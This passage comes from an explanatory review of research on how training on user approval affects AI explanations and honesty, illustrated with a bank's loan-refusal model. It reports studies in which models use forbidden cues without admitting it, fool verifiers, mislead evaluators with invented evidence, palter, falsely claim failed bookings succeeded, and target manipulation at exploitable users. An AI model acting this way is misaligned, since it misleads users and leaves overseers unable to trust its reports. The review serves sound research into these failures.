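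Some explanations failed badly, which the average doesn't show. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A user who saw only the first answer would have no reason to give it a thumbs-down, since it states a clear and respectable principle. Moral dilemmas had the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, at 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes.

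In the same paper, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 36 to 32 percent for the GPT-5 family. They take the drop as evidence that a model has information about its own decisions, but the drop was small, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another competent model would have given. Models probably weigh symptoms in similar ways, so a sensible account of the symptoms helps to predict any model's answer. Such an account would fail in the loan applicant's situation, where the model's decision depends on something that a sensible lender would not have considered.

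The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The same explanations could have a precision of 80 percent and an NSG of one third if readers would have been right 70 percent of the time without them. Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess on every question, whereas Chen and colleagues dropped the questions that an explanation left open, which makes explanations look more reliable. Mayne and colleagues asked about cases close to the original, where the explanation should still apply. They criticise some of the 2023 questions for testing knowledge outside the explanation. For example, one explanation said that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and the further question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader cannot predict the model's answer without knowing its estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

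The biggest difference is probably who makes the predictions. Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could decline to guess, so part of that gain may come from answering more often. Even so, human volunteers in the same study gained only two points, and the models agreed with their predictions only about 60 percent of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report may therefore be much smaller for human readers. But the volunteers read explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and explanations from newer models might have helped them more.

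Neither 2026 paper asked people to rate the explanations, so neither bears on the 0.012 correlation. An NSG well above zero shows that explanations carry information about the model, and the large remaining gap shows that training has something to improve. It doesn't show that users' ratings would reward the more informative explanations. (Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG itself as a training incentive, which would bypass ratings altogether.)

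### Confidence and wrong answers

Explanations affected the volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this rise may come from seeing the same question twice, but the volunteers clearly felt they understood the model much better than their predictions showed. If the bank asked applicants whether an explanation had helped them understand the decision, it would be measuring this feeling of understanding.

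*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. A developer who trains on approval might therefore get longer explanations that are no better. When the researchers adjusted explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Readers can use a statement of uncertainty, but they cannot tell from the text alone that one is missing.

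In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer a question, read a model's explanation without separately seeing the model's answer, and then answer again. They counted an explanation as useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and as not useful if the majority answer was wrong after reading. If the majority was right both times, they could not tell what the explanation had contributed. On StrategyQA, 20 percent of explanations by GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, were useful and 26 percent were not. For T5-Large, a much smaller model, the figures were 15 and 44 percent.

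The "not useful" group includes cases where readers were wrong from the start, so it overstates how often explanations misled people. A follow-up test gives better evidence of harm. Crowdworkers answered related questions before and after reading the explanation of the original one. The explanations that had not been useful often lowered their accuracy, so some people gave up correct answers. One of the original questions was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but readers ended up with yes after reading in the explanation that the two had recorded together and that Atkins had a reputation as a good friend.

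Readers can also reach the right answer through a false explanation. When asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a literary movement of the 1920s, one model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s. Readers changed their answer to yes, which is correct, so Joshi and colleagues counted the explanation as useful. A sincere thumbs-up from one of these readers would have rewarded the model's factual error.

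These models are several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. People are less likely to have become better at spotting fluently worded errors about things they don't know.

### Training explanations for their readers

The 2022 project came close to training explanations on user feedback by having crowdworkers rate and comment on a question-answering system's answers. The better-known projects since then have aimed to help readers, but they computed the reward automatically and used people mainly to test the results. The reason is practical, since Joshi and colleagues considered it infeasible to ask people for scores as often as training needs them.

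Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trained T5-Large to write an explanation and then an answer. They called the method MaRio. The model first learned from explanations by GPT-3, and then from four rewards:

- **Plausibility:** a language model trained to verify common-sense statements scored how likely the explanation was to be true.
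- **Diversity:** a program counted repeated phrases.
- **Consistency:** the reward was the amount by which the explanation raised another model's probability of giving the correct answer.
- **Correctness:** the model earned a point if its own answer was right.

During training, the researchers sorted the model's explanations into groups by score and put each group's label in front of the text. To get a good explanation later, they supplied the label for the highest scores. This is like putting a favourable comment before the question.

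On five sets of questions, crowdworkers compared MaRio's explanations with those of a version that had only imitated GPT-3. They preferred only MaRio's in 67 to 83 percent of cases, and also found its explanations more plausible. Its answers improved too, from 58 to 65 percent correct on StrategyQA. Training only for correct answers did not improve the explanations as much. On one of the other sets, crowdworkers preferred MaRio's explanations to those of a model trained that way by 70 percent to 23.

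None of the four rewards measures faithfulness. Consistency here means that an explanation supports the correct answer, regardless of what the model answered or why. If the bank applied MaRio to its refusals and treated each refusal as the correct answer, explanation A would score at least as well as explanation B on every reward, because it is sensible, does not repeat itself, and makes a refusal seem more likely. The applicant would probably prefer explanation A too.

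Factual correctness was harder to reward. Ramnath and colleagues tried rewarding explanations that a larger language model judged to be true. The trained model began repeating true statements, and answered a question about whether snow leopards can swim with "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." When the researchers added a reward for varied wording, the model wrote incomplete explanations instead. For example, it defined hypothermia but didn't say whether someone on Venus would suffer from it. A reader would notice both faults immediately, so user feedback could have helped here.

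Joshi and colleagues rewarded T5-Large for explanations that helped another language model answer related questions. They used a model because people would have been too slow. For each original question, they prepared a few rephrased or similar questions with known answers, which crowdworkers had checked. One small model answered these without the explanation, and another answered them with it. A related question scored 1 if only the model with the explanation was right, 0 if both were right, and −1 if the model with the explanation was wrong. The reward was the most common score.

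After training, the share of explanations that were useful to people rose from 15.1 to 17.0 percent, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1 to 40.2 percent. The model's own answers became slightly less accurate. The gains were small, and Joshi and colleagues say that their reward correlated only weakly (0.23) with usefulness to human readers. The MaRio project trained a model of the same size with closely related methods and also tested it on StrategyQA. People preferred MaRio's explanations in 83 percent of cases there, while the share of useful explanations in Joshi and colleagues' project rose by only about two percentage points. The measures are too different for a direct comparison, but it looks easier to write explanations that people prefer than ones that help them.

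In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI set out to make a model's solutions easier to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

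The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller language model that had learned to recognise correct solutions. They rewarded the main model for solutions that the verifier rated as correct and that were in fact correct in its helpful role, or wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on data that included the latest solutions, so it had to learn to catch subtler errors. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge. By the end, they were as easy to check as before training and correct considerably more often, though less often than when the model was rewarded for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

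Here the reward came from the verifier and a list of known answers, and the contractors only tested the result. The known answers were essential because, in a variant that rewarded only the verifier's approval, the model could learn to convince a small verifier with solutions that were mostly wrong. Retraining the verifier on these failures made it harder to fool, but the researchers found no clear evidence that people could judge the solutions better. For the bank, a similar method would need a known answer for why the model refused, which no file of past applications contains.

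Kirchner and colleagues explicitly distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned. A legible solution lets readers check whether the answer is right, which may be all they need for an arithmetic problem. To avoid the legibility tax, they suggest letting one model reason without having to be legible and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable justification. This might well give readers clearer text without reducing accuracy, but the text would be one step further from the process that produced the answer.

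## Does rewarding approval make explanations less faithful?

Training on people's ratings can make explanations less faithful, even if those ratings have almost nothing to do with how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour. Raters and reward models see only the text of a reply, and some true reasons make a bad impression. When a model gets better answers by relying on a factor that readers object to, the reply that scores highest uses the factor without mentioning it.

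### The incentive to leave a factor out

Suppose the bank trains its model on old applications with known outcomes. The model earns one point for correctly predicting whether an applicant repaid. The bank's instructions forbid the model to use postcodes, and the reward model takes off half a point if the explanation mentions one. Suppose also that the model is right 70 percent of the time without the postcode and 85 percent with it.

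| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the postcode | 0.70 |
| Uses the postcode and says so | 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 |
| Uses the postcode and cites the applicant's debts | 0.85 |

Training would therefore make the model use postcodes more often and leave them out of its explanations more often. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Without the half-point penalty, a reply that mentioned the postcode would score the same as one that omitted it, and training would favour neither.

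Making the decision first and rewarding only the explanation would remove the incentive to use postcodes. But the penalty would still favour explanation A over explanation B, and the calculations with β showed how much a modest gap in reward can change the model's behaviour.

Admitting a factor's influence may lower an explanation's rating even when no rule forbids using that factor. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer B. They collected pairs of replies that both switched to the cued answer, where only one admitted the cue's influence. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Leaving out ties, the reply without the admission scored higher in 63 percent of the pairs from a Gemini model and 71 percent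 of those from a Qwen model. Some prompts told the model not to be swayed, which could explain the lower scores for admissions, but the pattern also appeared with the professor's remark, which came with no such instruction.

Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model may treat a true admission as a hallucination because it has no information that the cue changed the answer. Length could matter too. Among cases where the shorter reply won, the reply that didn't mention the cue won 69 to 82 percent of the time, so a penalty for long replies would also discourage admissions. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a substitute for reward models they could not access, and they did not train any model on its ratings.

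### Math Book and BiasQA

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) did train models under this kind of incentive. They built two settings in which the prompt contains something useful and an instruction not to use it.

In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the solution to the problem at hand. The instructions forbid the model to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model picks a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about a client who heard good reviews of a toolmaker's service. The instructions forbid relying on stereotypes about which gender does which job. Neither pronoun is correct, so the researchers count how often the model picks the stereotypical one.

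The researchers first tested how a publicly available reward model scores replies that admit using the solution. A larger language model wrote three replies to each of 200 algebra problems: a wrong one, a correct one that admitted using the solution, and a correct one that did not. The reward model gave high scores to correct replies without the admission and lower scores to those with it. When the researchers deleted the instruction not to use the solution from the prompt, both kinds of correct reply scored well. The reward model was therefore penalising replies that admitted breaking the instruction, and it could not detect a breach that the reply didn't mention.

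To measure how much a model relied on the forbidden information, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, broke the rules even before further training. Its accuracy on Math Book was 18.1 points higher when the prompt contained the solution, but how often it admitted using the solution differed by only 1.6 points.

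The researchers then applied reward models in two ways. The simpler way is best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of N replies and the language model stays unchanged. With the larger of two reward models, selecting the best of 16 replies instead of using a single reply raised accuracy on Math Book from 75.2 to 93.6 percent and lowered admissions from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. In BiasQA, it raised stereotypical answers from 56.7 to 72.4 percent and admissions from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

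The Math Book result is weaker evidence of unfaithful explanations than it looks. The advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, which implies that accuracy without the solution rose from about 56 to 79 percent. Picking the best of 16 replies helps with algebra, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence of more cheating. The fall in admissions amounts to about three of the 254 test problems. BiasQA gives stronger evidence, because the effect of the occupation on the answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, much faster than the admissions did.

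The second method was DPO. For each prompt, the language model wrote ten replies, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies became the chosen and rejected ones. After training, the researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when it had the forbidden information and the explanation did not mention using it.

With the larger reward model, unfaithful explanations in BiasQA rose from 13.7 to 20.8 percent (about 43 to 66 of the 315 test sentences). With the smaller one, the share barely changed, at 13.2 percent. These figures come from the model's single most likely reply. When the researchers sampled 16 replies and took the majority answer, the share rose from 14.1 to 25.0 percent with the larger reward model and fell to 9.8 percent with the smaller one. Whether DPO made the explanations worse in BiasQA therefore depended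 on which reward model ranked the replies. Using a stereotype without mentioning it improves a reply's ranking only if the reward model already scores the stereotypical answer higher, and perhaps the smaller one did this less.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the problem to information the reward model lacks, so they supply it. They run each prompt a second time without the forbidden information. If the result suggests that the model relied on that information, they add a sentence to the end of the reply, written as if the model were admitting that it used the solutions or a stereotype. The reward model then scores the reply with this sentence included, and it doesn't need to be retrained.

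They tried two rules for when to add the confession. The broad rule adds it whenever removing the forbidden information changes the answer. The narrow rule also requires that the original answer be the correct or stereotypical one and that the new answer not be. The narrow rule produces fewer false alarms, but the developer has to know which answer the forbidden information points to. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations after each kind of training.

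| Training | Math Book, most likely reply | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, most likely reply | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| – with confessions, broad rule | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| – with confessions, narrow rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| DPO, larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
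| – with confessions, broad rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| – with confessions, narrow rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The remedy worked well in BiasQA, where it cut unfaithful explanations from 20.8 percent to 10.7 or 12.3 percent with the larger reward model, below the level before training. On Math Book, the improvement was never more than four points, and the broad rule made the results slightly worse with the larger reward model. One likely reason is that a small model often gets an algebra problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so its answer can change between the two runs even if it never used the solution.

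The researchers also checked that the information in the confession mattered, not just its wording. When they added the confession to every reply in best-of-N selection, whether or not the answer had changed, this did little to reduce the model's reliance on the forbidden information. They then gave the Math Book models questions about software in the same format, as a preliminary test of whether the benefit carries over. The narrow rule reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons and the broad rule in two, while admissions stayed about the same.

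Every reply that fails the test gets the confession, even if its explanation is already truthful. The remedy therefore mostly penalises using the forbidden information, and explanations become more faithful largely because the model uses that information less and so has less to disclose. This suits a bank that wants its model to stop using postcodes, but it would do less for the refused applicant, because the decision on her application is already final. Explanations A and B of her refusal would carry the same confession, so B would gain an advantage only if the reward model detected that A contradicts the confession.

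These experiments used small models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in two settings built to contain a conflict, and no users took part. A language model judged whether each explanation contained an admission. Its labels matched the researchers' on 95 of 100 Math Book replies but only 79 of 100 BiasQA replies, where it tended to find admissions that weren't there. Planted information also makes the test artificial. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading reasoning on naturally worded questions too, though it describes such cases as rare.

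### Evidence that training can help

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) expected training on human preferences to lower faithfulness and found the opposite. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 models, one trained only to continue text and one then also trained to follow instructions, which usually includes training on people's preferences. The models answered and explained 20 questions from American medical licensing exams.

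The faithfulness score is the correlation between two lists and runs from −1 to 1. The first list records how much the answer shifts when the researchers change each concept in a question, such as a symptom or the patient's age, one at a time. The second records a language model's judgement of how important the explanation makes each concept sound. In the refused loan example, if the concepts are postcode, debt ratio and income, and only the postcode affected the decision, the first list is 1, 0, 0. Explanation B yields the same list and scores 1. Explanation A yields 0, 1, 0 and scores −0.5.

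With instruction training, the faithfulness score rose from 0.084 to 0.217 for the model with 70 billion parameters and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the one with 8 billion. These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only 20 questions. The 90 percent interval for the smaller model runs from −0.27 to 0.31 without instruction training and from −0.01 to 0.59 with it. All four intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with none of the models being faithful and with training having no effect. Changing only the prompt moved the score about as much, with the smaller instruction-trained model scoring between 0.143 and 0.418 on the same exam questions.

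McMillan and colleagues doubt the size of the effect. The untrained versions rambled and changed their answers erratically when a question changed slightly, which made their explanations hard to judge. The trained models may score better partly because they follow instructions more consistently. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of rewarding approval, because instruction training normally includes imitating example answers too.

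Even if the result is correct, it does not contradict the experiments with Math Book and BiasQA. The answers to exam questions about diagnosis and treatment depend mostly on symptoms and test results, and raters are unlikely to object when a model cites those. When a model's true reasons are acceptable, a rater who prefers clear and relevant explanations has little reason to penalise a faithful one.

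### When only the answer earns a reward

If rewarding text that reads well makes explanations less faithful, a developer might stop rewarding the text. Many recent models learn to reason this way, with a program that checks only the final answer. This reward can neither penalise nor reward an admission in the reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time in these tests, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Training on correct answers raised these rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Young takes this as a sign that such training actively separates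 a model's behavior from its stated reasoning. A more cautious reading is that the training rewarded using the hints but didn't reward mentioning them.

Chua and Evans are more hopeful. When a professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, its explanation acknowledged the influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but not its reasoning training. They suggest that writing down a piece of evidence may help a model weigh it, so rewarding correct answers could indirectly encourage models to disclose what influenced them. But reasoning models also write two to five times as much, which leaves more room to mention an influence. The advantage disappeared when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", an influence that all the models they tested almost never acknowledged.

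A more direct test compares the same model before and after training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only the answers. They cut its reasoning short after each token (a word or part of a word), made it answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its final answer still was from its value after the full reasoning:

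$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\left(p_k \,\|\, p_T\right).$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS measures the difference between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If the bank's model assigns the same probability to a refusal before it writes the paragraph about debts as it does afterwards, the CIR is zero and the paragraph had no influence.

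Accuracy improved with training, but the CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. The CIR probably fell because the model could learn many of the tasks without reasoning in words. A model trained to answer directly did about as well or better on tasks where the written reasoning had ended up nearly irrelevant. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) similarly reports that faithfulness often fell during training on correct answers in models that also process images.

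A low CIR means that the text had little effect on the answer, which is a different fault from leaving something out. Yu and colleagues therefore show that rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure that it depends on the reasoning, but they don't show that such rewards teach models to hide things.

A model's reasoning can also mention influences that its reply to the user leaves out. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models with hints and searched their text for words that refer to the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, which goes further than the evidence. A keyword search is a rough measure, a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and the test did not compare models before and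 after training. Still, users normally rate the final answer, so a bank that showed applicants only that part would collect ratings of text that may already omit the true reason.

### What decides the direction

The clearest danger is rewarding the decision and the explanation together when using an objectionable factor earns a better score. Training then rewards the model both for using the factor and for not mentioning it, as in BiasQA with the larger reward model. Rewarding only the explanation removes the incentive to use the factor but not the incentive to hide it. Where readers don't mind the true reason, neither incentive applies, and training a rambling model to answer the question coherently could well make it more faithful.

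The algorithm seems to matter less than what it rewards. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) used DPO to train models to follow an intermediate step that researchers had altered. On several tasks, this made the models' answers depend more on that step, and it worked better than stronger instructions did. On a fact-checking task, however, one model's accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent while this kind of faithfulness stayed almost unchanged, at about 0.3. DPO can thus raise faithfulness when the preferred replies are the faithful ones, but improving a model's answers doesn't necessarily make it more faithful.

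*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the findings also look more contradictory than they are because studies measure faithfulness differently. A test of whether a model admits using hints, a correlation over medical concepts, and the effect of cutting reasoning short could all give different results for the same model.

A penalty doesn't explain every omission either. In the hiring task that Arcuschin and colleagues ran alongside their loan task, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 percentage points but seldom gave the language as a reason, although a recruiter could easily defend that reason. The other six models cited it often enough to pass the same test. Removing the penalty for unwelcome reasons would therefore not make a model mention everything that influenced it.

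The damage to the bank's explanations would probably be uneven. Applicants accept income as a reason, so explanations that truthfully cite it would still get a thumbs-up, but the model would truthfully cite postcodes less often. If most refusals depend on income and debts, average faithfulness could stay high or even rise while the explanations of postcode refusals got worse.

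## Can training for approval teach a model to mislead its users?

Besides asking the bank's model for its reasons, a refused applicant might ask whether her file contains a mistake or when she can apply again. Both questions have right and wrong answers whatever the reason for the refusal, and a misleading reply leaves her with a false belief about her own situation. Training on her approval rewards replies that she believes, and she often has to rate a reply before she can find out whether it is true.

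### Raters who see only part of what happened

What training rewards in such cases is the subject of a theory by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A rater sees some of what the model did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the result by how good she expects it to be. Let J(π) be the average true value to her of a way of behaving π, and J_obs(π) the average value as she estimates it. It follows from the definitions that

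$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi),$$

where Ē⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates what she got and Ē⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it. Training on her ratings raises J_obs. It may do this by giving her something better, but it may also make her overestimate more or underestimate less.

Suppose the behaviour with the highest ratings is not the truly best behaviour. Its ratings are higher than those of the best behaviour but its true value is lower, so either the overestimates have grown or the underestimates have shrunk. Lang and colleagues call the growth in overestimates deceptive inflation, because results look better than they are. They call the reduction in underestimates overjustification, because the model gives up some true value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur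 whenever what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

Suppose the loan applicant asks the model to check her file for mistakes, and the model's lookup fails. An honest reply admits this and passes her case to an employee, which is worth 2 points to her. A false reply claims that the check found no mistakes, which would be worth 5 points if true but is actually worth nothing. She cannot see the lookup and thinks it 80 percent likely that the check took place, so she values the false reply at 4 points. With β = 0.5 and this 2-point lead, training raises the false reply's share from 50 to 98 percent of all replies. She would value the honest reply more only if she thought it less than 40 percent likely that the check took place.

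Now suppose the lookup works. The most useful reply takes two lines to say that the file is correct and explain how to appeal, and it is worth 5 points. But she has grown wary and thinks there is only a 50% chance that such a short reply is based on a real check, so she values it at 2.5. A ten-page record of every step would remove her doubts. It is worth only 4 points because it takes her an evening to read, but she values it at the full 4, so training favours it over the more useful short reply.

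If the rater knew exactly how often the model makes false claims, and reasoned perfectly, she would discount them and the gap would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Their result also applies to DPO, because the problem comes from the feedback rather than the algorithm. Experiments with real raters are needed to measure how large the gap is in practice.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

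The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters (small for the time), on tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

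The researchers did not reward correctness. For the passages, they used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and, in a separate run, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the students who would later judge the programs. In a pilot study, those students mostly wrote a few simple tests.

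People then judged replies from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong replies they accepted, before and after |
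|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain their errors, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained than before. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. One passed all the tests a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones.

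In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report that rewarding correct answers and programs directly raised correctness, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On questions about the passages, the model learned to pick the right answer but not to argue for it, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. On programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the program worked. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by their gains in approval would probably have chosen training for approval, even though it had not made the model any better.

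A later re-examination weakens the main result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models were not given the passages and that the model in training was given only the beginning of each one. According to GPT-4o, the shortened text lacked information needed to settle the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Because the model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

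Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but showed both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

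This re-run covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would still accept the remaining wrong answers. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and object only to using this experiment to measure how strong that incentive is under ordinary conditions.

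The flaw they found still fairly describes the applicant's position. She rates replies about a lookup she can't see, much as the reward model rated arguments about a passage it never received. Unlike the model in the experiment, the bank's model usually has the information it needs to answer truthfully. The question is whether that is enough to keep it truthful.

### When the model knows and the user doesn't

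*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small Llama models in a simulated shop. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for statements made without regard for their truth. In the test, a shopper who can see only the prices asks for a product with a certain feature. The model has a table of features, but the relevant entry may be missing. The researchers compared versions of the models from before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction.

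| What the model's table showed about the cheapest product | Replies claiming it had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last row matters most, because the model had been given the correct information and usually contradicted it. Meanwhile, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of replies the top rating, far more than before training.

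A model might make such claims because training has confused it about the facts. To test this, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then measured how closely its claims to shoppers followed these beliefs:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a statement, y is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the opposite, and r is the correlation between the two. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is 0. If it also asserts the third, the index rises to 0.42, and if it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement and denies the rest, the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would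 score 0 as well, so the index measures indifference to the truth, not lying.

Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still represented the facts but had become less committed to reporting them. Their conclusion rests on the fairly rough assumption that the multiple-choice answers are a good measure of what the model represents as true.

The researchers also had a language model look for four kinds of misleading text. In the shop, paltering, which means using literally true statements to create a false impression, increased the most, by 57.8 points. Replies with paltering were associated with worse purchases, and this association was nearly twice as strong after training. Explanation A would also count as paltering.

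Outside the shop, the effects were much smaller. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading text became 8 to 10 points more common, and on political questions they became 4 to 10 points more common. The effects of training for satisfaction in one kind of conversation may not carry over far to others. These figures are also less reliable than those for false claims about features, which can be checked against a product table. When people labelled replies for the four kinds of text, they agreed with one another little more than chance, although the language model's labels usually matched the majority's.

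Some of the problem appears without any new training. When the researchers told existing models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, as a bank's assistant does, all four kinds of misleading text became more common. Unsupported claims by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, rose by 26.7 points.

### Misleading only the users who reward it

The shop model made its claims to shoppers in general. But users reveal more about themselves than paid annotators do, and a model trained on their reactions can learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users and rate the replies. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs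 only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single replies.

There were four settings, and within a few rounds of training the model behaved harmfully in all of them:

- **Personal problems:** it supported users' wishes to do things that would harm them or others.
- **Booking travel:** it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.
- **Advice on a risky decision:** more users went on to make the harmful choice.
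- **Political questions:** it agreed with users' views, however extreme.

In these runs, harmful replies could earn a thumbs-up from every simulated user. That is plausible for the failed bookings, since no user can see the booking system, but not for personal problems, where many people would object to a reply that encouraged them to harm themselves. The researchers therefore repeated the personal-problems setting with only 2 percent of users whose thumbs-up could be won by harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation and behaved harmfully with them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

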